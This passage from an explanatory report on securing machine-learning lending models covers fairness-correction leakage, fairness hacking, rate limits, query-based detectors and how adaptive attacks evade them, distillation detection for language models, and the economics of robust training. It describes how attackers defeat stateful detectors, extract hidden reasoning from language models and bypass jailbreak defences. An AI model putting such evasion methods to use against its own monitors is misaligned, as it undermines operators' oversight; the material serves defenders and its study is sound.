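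An attacker who sees the models' internal features as well as their scores gains less from comparing the biased and corrected models than one who sees only the scores. On CelebA, the attacker with both inferred gender correctly 83.4% of the time from the biased model, 82.9% from the corrected model and 87.6% from the two models together.

The gains in membership inference are modest, and the strict test still finds only 1–2% of training photographs. The gender attack improved far more on two of the datasets, but anyone who has a photograph of a face can usually guess the person's gender without attacking a model. The attack would do more harm with loan records that don't state the trait, but the same numbers may not apply there because Tian and colleagues tested only image classifiers. They cite earlier work by Chang and Shokri in which fairness interventions on decision trees made ordinary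 membership inference more successful.

A lender that replaces a biased model makes this attack possible. An outsider can save the old model's scores and submit the same records again after the change, or complain about bias and wait for a correction. Switching customers over gradually is riskier because both models are then available at once. The lender should take the old version off the public endpoint as soon as the new one is ready, and keep any copy it needs for audits offline. It can't take back scores it has already sent, so returning only decisions or rounded scores helps most if it starts before the replacement.

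Tian and colleagues also tried differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of each record. On CelebA, it cut the two-model membership attack from 60.6% to 53.4% and the gender attack from 75.2% to 57.3%. The noise also made the models less accurate at their main task. The original biased model leaked more on its own than its replacement did, so these findings are not a good reason to keep a biased model.

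Publicly describing the fairness correction can also help an attacker infer sensitive attributes. Suppose an attacker has guessed the sex of everyone in a training set, and the guesses imply approval rates of 50% for women and 65% for men. If the attacker knows that the lender forced the rates to be equal, they can infer that some guesses are wrong and change the least certain ones until the rates match. *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction* (2022) shows that knowing a fairness rule can improve such guesses. Keeping the rule secret offers limited protection, because an attacker can measure several kinds of unfairness in the model and assume that its owner corrected for whichever is smallest.

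### Choosing the test after seeing the results

Someone may be able to hide a model's discrimination through selective reporting, without changing the model. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes two ways to do this and compares them to scientists searching their data until something looks significant.

One way is to choose the groups. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of four groups:

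| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic group A | 40 approved | 60 approved | 100 of 200 |
| Ethnic group B | 60 approved | 40 approved | 100 of 200 |
| Total | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

Reports on sex and on ethnicity each show a ratio of 1.00, but the ratio for women in group A compared with men in the same group is 0.67. An operator who has seen all the figures can publish only the first two.

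The other way is to choose a favorable fairness measure. If a lender approves 95% of the protected group and 99% of the comparison group, the adverse impact ratio is 0.96, which is close to parity, yet the lender refuses the protected group five times as often. Meding and Hagendorff found similar disagreement between measures in a model that predicts how much medical care people will use, based on a US health survey. Of 12 fairness measures, four indicated bias against white people and eight against Black people.

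Their main remedy is to choose the groups and measures before looking at the results, give reasons for the choice and publish confidence intervals. They also recommend correcting for the number of comparisons, but a dishonest company could test dozens of irrelevant attributes so that the correction lets it report no significant discrimination. In the health survey, one racial gap of 12.1 percentage points had a 95% interval of 0.3 to 23.8, but the interval included zero after a correction for all 134 attributes in the data. An auditor should ask for the original, dated list of planned tests.

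### What the software checks

Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 are established open-source packages for comparing a model's results across groups. Newer research tools cover monitoring and more specialised tests. *FairMon* (2026), for example, presents a graphical tool for tracking decisions over time.

| Tool | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Fairlearn | Any chosen measure, such as approval or error rates, for each group, with the difference or ratio between groups |
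| AI Fairness 360 | Many group measures, and whether similar people get similar results |
| FairMon | Whether a stream of decisions keeps to fairness rules that the user writes |
| KAISEN | Gaps in errors and calibration between patient groups, their statistical significance, and changes over time |
| BADAAS | Whether altered images can make a classifier's answers depend on a person's group |

Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 also include methods for making a model fairer. Cerreta and Costa released BADAAS, the program behind their attack, so that developers could test their own systems.

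Meding and Hagendorff wrote in 2023 that, as far as they knew, no standard package calculated confidence intervals by default. Fairlearn now offers them, but the user has to switch them on.

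## Which ordinary controls are worth paying for?

A clerk who asks for a payslip might catch one applicant who has invented an income, which a fairness monitor won't detect. Banks checked documents, kept records and restricted access long before they used machine learning, and the same controls slow down attacks on models. Attackers can get around all of them with enough effort, so it helps to know what that would take.

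| Control | Attack it mainly slows | How an attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Anonymous querying | Steals a key, buys access from a reseller or uses other people's identities |
| Rate limits | Copying, and searches that need many queries | Spreads the queries over more accounts or more time |
| Coarser outputs | Copying, and evasion guided by scores | Sends more queries and works from the decisions alone |
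| Input verification | False figures | Forges the document or lies in a field nobody checks |
| Logging | Attacks that continue after somebody could have noticed them | Keeps close to normal volumes, or deletes entries after breaking in |
| Detection of suspicious query sequences | Copying, and evasion by many small changes | Makes the queries more varied or mixes them with ordinary traffic |
| Version control | Rules and backdoors planted in scoring code | Hides the change in a large update or a third-party library |
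| Signed data | Changes to stored records and labels | Falsifies a record before anyone signs it |
| Human review | Implausible applications | Prepares an application that looks ordinary |

### Making trial and error slower

Authentication lets a company set limits for each caller. Almeida, writing on the engineering blog of the digital bank Nubank, gives the example of an insurer that accepts one application a month from each customer. If a lender had the same rule, an attacker who needed ten applications to find its income threshold, halving the possible range each time, would take ten months. With ten stolen identities, the attacker could test ten incomes at once, cut the range to an eleventh each month, and finish in three months.

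Almeida also suggests waiting some hours to tell applicants the outcome, even if the model has already produced it. This slows down attackers who need one answer before choosing the next query, but honest customers have to wait too.

Per-account limits do little against an organisation with thousands of accounts. In the copying campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026, accounts averaged about 670 exchanges, and a limit low enough to stop that would also have stopped many paying customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. The company therefore tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which the copiers had exploited most often.

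The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI give similar advice in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and sharing information between model providers, cloud platforms and resellers. A single provider sees only part of a campaign, because the copiers automatically switch to another route when one is blocked.

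### Returning less information

Rounding a score hides the effect of small changes. If the declined applicant claims an extra $100 of income, the estimated probability of repayment rises by about 0.001, and the old and new values both round to 0.39. But an attacker can try a bigger change. An extra $5,000 raises the probability by almost 0.05, which is still visible after rounding.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) note in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* that a defender can easily hinder score-based attacks by truncating the probabilities or adding noise. Attacks that use only the decisions often need up to tens of thousands of queries against an image classifier. The lender's formula has only two inputs, so two dozen queries are enough for such an attack, and coarser outputs protect it much less. If the lender adds noise, it should return the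 same noisy score each time it receives the same application. Otherwise an attacker can repeat the query and average the noise away.

Withholding text from a language model's answers is less reliable, because a caller may get the model to produce the text anyway. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract its models' private reasoning, which the final answers leave out. The operators manipulated their interactions with the models to make the reasoning reappear, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database.

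The US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers to make them less useful for training. They report that copiers already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A lender could hardly use this method, because a deliberately wrong decision would harm any applicant wrongly suspected of copying, and US lenders must give accurate reasons when they refuse credit.

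### Checking what applicants submit

Verifying what users submit protects against lies even when the attacker has a perfect copy of the model. Almeida recommends using slightly older information from a trusted source instead of the figures users supply. A lender could use last year's tax record, although this would understate the income of someone who has just had a pay rise. The lender has to check debts as well, or applicants may hide a loan instead.

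The lender doesn't have to check everybody's payslips. Suppose an applicant claims an income of 120 and a debt ratio of 0.10. If the true income is half that and the debt payments are as stated, the ratio is 0.20 and the logit is 0.80, so the lender would still approve the loan. It can limit the checks to people whose approval depends on the unverified figure.

Almeida also suggests grouping values into wide bands, so that small changes usually have no effect. This can backfire near the edge of a band. If the lender treats every income from 50 to 60 as 55, the declined applicant needs to claim only 50, rather than 51.25, to get the loan. Almeida warns that people may work out where the edges are.

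### Protecting data and code from insiders

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) recommend signing every training record together with its label. A digital signature is a code computed from the record and label with a secret key, and it no longer matches if anyone later changes either one. The next time the lender checked the signatures, it would have caught the employee who changed seven labels from "repaid" to "defaulted", unless that employee also had the key.

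An attacker can still falsify a record before it is signed, for example by getting a job as a labeller. Raff and colleagues point out that this affects only new data, so the company can go back to an earlier version. They also note that having several people label each record makes the attack harder. Signatures on individual records also don't reveal a biased selection. In the COMPAS experiments described earlier, attackers made a model less fair just by choosing which genuine records to add, and all of those records would have had valid signatures. The lender should therefore also sign the complete list of records in the training set.

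Version control records who changed the scoring code and when. It works best against a planted rule if a second person reads each change and the server accepts only code that has passed this review. Software teams often have these tools already, so a lender should set them up before it buys anything designed for machine learning.

### Alerts and human review

Logs are useful only if someone checks them, so Almeida recommends alerts based on business decisions instead of raw scores. One such alert goes off when the share of card purchases refused over six hours is more than 20% below its level a week earlier. If a bank normally refuses 2,000 purchases in that time, about 400 frauds that it used to catch could get through without triggering the alert. Additional frauds that the model approves would barely change the refusal rate, so the bank also needs to track confirmed fraud. Almeida suggests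 monitoring customer segments separately, because an attack on a small segment can go unnoticed in the overall average.

The bank should be able to act quickly on the alert. Almeida describes switches in the code that let staff tighten the approval threshold, replace a suspicious input with a neutral value, or fall back on a model that doesn't use that input. The fallback model will usually be less accurate, but the bank only has to use it while the attack lasts.

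Almeida considers frequent retraining the only sustainable defence at scale, since it outdates an attacker's copy and lets the next model learn from known exploits. But retraining can also teach the model to treat fraud as legitimate if undetected frauds enter the data as good customers.

Human reviewers can catch problems that no automated rule covers, but they rely on the same documents as the software, so a forged payslip may fool them too. They are also expensive, so lenders tend to reserve them for cases that another check has flagged.

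### Detectors that look for near-duplicate queries

Someone searching for an input that fools a model usually sends many slightly different versions of it. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed keeping a history of queries to recognise such a search. They also introduced query blinding, which disguises the similarity between queries. A later detector, Blacklight, converts segments of each image into short codes and rejects an image that shares too many codes with an earlier one. It compares queries from all accounts, so opening new ones doesn't help the attacker. No attack succeeded in its developers' tests.

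*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that defeated Blacklight and three similar detectors by learning from the queries they rejected. The attack first sends queries at different distances from one another to find how similar they can be before the detector rejects them. It then continues the search with queries just far enough apart to avoid rejection. Its best versions raised the success rate from almost 0% to almost 100% against each detector.

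A stricter detector would catch more of these disguised queries, but it would also reject more honest ones. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper bounds on the detection rates of a general class of such detectors. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) adds that harmless queries can be unexpectedly similar. This would be a serious problem for the lender, because many honest applicants have nearly the same income and debt ratio.

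Lee and colleagues tried to reduce the false alarms with a second check. Their detector groups similar images, using secret random choices that an attacker can't predict, then examines how the model's scores change over time. An attacker chooses each query in response to the last answer, while frames from a surveillance camera may look alike but arrive in an order that doesn't depend on the scores. The detector caught all the attacks in their main tests with a false alarm rate of at most 6%, compared with 97% and 42% for an earlier detector. A 6% rate would still mean 600 false alarms for every 10,000 harmless sequences.

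Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with language models. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, grouping similar queries stopped standard iterative attacks but not attacks adapted to the defence.

### A detector for copying traffic

Copying a language model doesn't require near-duplicates. The queries can be ordinary questions that look suspicious only in bulk. In June 2026, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, presented a detector that compares 1,500 queries at a time with past traffic that the operator believes to be normal. A small language model turns each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The detector then calculates

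difference = average similarity within the new queries + average similarity within normal queries − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

If the new queries are normal traffic, all three averages might be 0.50, and the difference is zero. If many of them are about one narrow subject, their average similarity might be 0.70 to each other and 0.45 to normal traffic. The difference is then 0.70 + 0.50 − (2 × 0.45) = 0.30.

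The operator needs no examples of attacks to set the alarm level. They compare samples of normal traffic with each other 1,000 times and set the level at the value that 95% of the results stay below. Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 combinations of copying attacks and normal text queries, and adapted several older detectors to the same task. The last three columns show how often each method raised an alarm when the attacker sent the given share of the queries.

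| Method | False alarms | Attacker sends 5% | Attacker sends 10% | Attacker sends all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New detector | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 100% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 100% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 77.8% |

An endpoint that receives 1.5 million queries a day would have 1,000 sets of queries to check. The new detector would produce about three false alarms a day, while Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far queries lie from the centre of normal traffic, would produce about 142. The original version of PRADA, which was designed for image queries, did even worse on text, flagging 51.6% of normal users and 49.0% of attackers.

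Attackers can respond by choosing queries that look more normal. Liu and colleagues tested this in one setting, where detection at a 5% share fell from 84% to 70% for one version of the attack and 78% for another. The resulting copies were also less accurate, at about 67% instead of 76%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attacker might do better.

The operator's sample of normal traffic is another weak point, because it may already contain an attacker's traffic. When 1% of the sample came from the attacker, the detection rate for attacks making up 5% of traffic fell from about 60% to 31%. When 5% of the sample came from the attacker, the detector missed almost all of these attacks and raised false alarms on 63% of normal traffic.

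This detector could be worth its cost for a busy language model endpoint, but it would not protect the lender's formula. The two dozen queries needed to copy that formula make up only 1.6% of a set of 1,500. Smaller sets don't help. When the detector checked 100 queries at a time and attack queries made up 5% of them, it caught only 1.2% of attacks.

Some evidence also comes from a service in use. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that new methods have cut the amount of data copiers obtain by around 90% to 99%. The company calls this early evidence, and the figure depends on its own estimate of how much copying it would otherwise have seen. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) puts the false alarm rate below 0.1%, but adds that customers may have to pay for legitimate requests the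 system blocks.

### How far to trust reported protection

Most published defences have weaker evidence behind them than the attacks they are meant to stop. In their November 2026 review of 120 studies on language models offered as services, Zhou and colleagues found that 64.3% of the attack and measurement studies included a production service, compared with 30.0% of the defence studies. Of the 120 studies, 44.2% concerned the model's behaviour, such as whether it follows its owner's rules, but none of the 50 defences addressed attacks that run up costs.

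Access may explain part of the gap in testing. Anyone with an account can attack a commercial model, but only the provider can install 30 of the 50 defences. A defence that nobody has tried on a production service may still work, but its developers don't know how well it performs with real customers or how many of them it blocks.

It is more worrying that only five of 20 defences meant to protect a model's behaviour were fully tested against attackers who knew about the defence and adapted to it. Zhou and colleagues cite Nasr and others, who bypassed all 12 defences they tried, with success rates above 90% against most of them. The original papers had mostly reported rates near zero.

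A company should treat a published detection rate as the best it can expect. Before paying for a product, the company can run it on past traffic to count the false alarms, then hire someone with full knowledge of how the product works to attack it.

### When a robust model pays for itself

A company can also train the model itself to resist manipulated inputs. Such robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and Raff and colleagues offer a simple way to decide whether the exchange is worthwhile. Let A be the accuracy of the normal model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of predictions that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and an error on an attacked input costs cₐ. The average cost of errors per prediction is

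normal model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

The model assumes that every attack on the normal model succeeds and that the robust model stops every attack, although it still misjudges attacked inputs as often as any others. Setting the two costs equal and cancelling the errors they share gives

cₐp(A − z) = cₙ(1 − p)z

z = cₐpA / (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp)

If both kinds of error cost the same, this simplifies to z = pA. With a normal accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of predictions, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate. The table shows the largest acceptable loss, in percentage points, for other costs and attack rates.

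| Share of predictions that are attacks | Same cost as an ordinary error | 10 times the cost | 100 times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8.6 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 8.7 | 47.7 |

In the last cell, a robust model that is right only 47% of the time would still break even. Attacks account for about 95% of the normal model's total cost there, so stopping them makes up for many more ordinary mistakes. Raff and colleagues say that the costs of the two kinds of error may differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves a loan to a country that won't help recover it. A factor of 100 seems high for most lenders, since they can also lose much of the loan in an ordinary default.

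The assumptions about which attacks succeed favour the robust model. If that model stopped only half of the attacks, the acceptable loss at a 1% attack rate would fall from 0.95 to about 0.48 points with equal costs, and from 48 to about 32 points with the hundredfold cost.

The basic formula also omits the cost of training, which Raff and colleagues say can be 100 to over 1,000 times higher for a robust model. With equal error costs, a robust model that costs an extra D per prediction saves money only if an error costs more than D / (pA − z). Suppose robust training adds $40,000 over 100,000 applications, so D is $0.40, and lowers accuracy by half a point. An error must then cost more than 0.40 / 0.0045, or about $89. A bad loan usually costs far more than that, so lost accuracy is a bigger concern than the training bill for a lender with a small model.

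Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build a robust model yet. They also write that robustness helps most when the normal model is least accurate, but their formula implies the opposite, because the acceptable loss rises with the normal model's accuracy.

### Changing the system instead

A lender can price other controls the same way. Suppose 1% of applications contain a false income, each costs the lender $5,000, and a payslip check stops 70% of them. The check then saves an average of $35 per application. If it costs $10 and drives away 2% of honest applicants, each worth $500 in profit, the total cost is about $20 per application, so the check pays for itself. If only 0.1% of applications contain a false income, the check saves just $3.50 per application, and the lender should check only people whose approval depends on the stated income.

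To use either calculation, the lender needs to estimate how common attacks are. Raff and colleagues recommend auditing a random sample of predictions. If checks of 300 applications find no manipulation, the lender can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks. Both figures assume that the auditors would recognise every manipulated application.

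Raff and colleagues argue more broadly that changing the system around a model is often cheaper and more certain than changing the model. For the Shanghai tax fraud, in which criminals fooled a face check with animated photographs, they suggest registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key. They reviewed eight well-known attacks and found robust training most useful after a data breach has exposed the model or its data, and when customers receive the software and can take it apart, as with antivirus programs.

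They based their estimates of how likely each kind of attack is partly on their own judgement, and some now look too low. They doubted that anyone would steal a model when building one might be easier, but the US agencies describe copying as central to how several Chinese companies develop their models. They also put the chance of poisoning near zero for an average company, but that is hard to assume for a lender where many employees and contractors can edit the training data.

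Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments and their suppliers, for banks and other financial institutions, and for companies whose models become part of other companies' products. These organisations face well-funded attackers or offer attackers large rewards, so they are advised to assess all their models and make the ones at highest risk more robust, as well as improving the surrounding system. The lender in the running example belongs to this group. However, its formula has only two inputs, and no training method can make the formula distinguish a false income of 52 from a real one, so the lender should start by checking the payslip.
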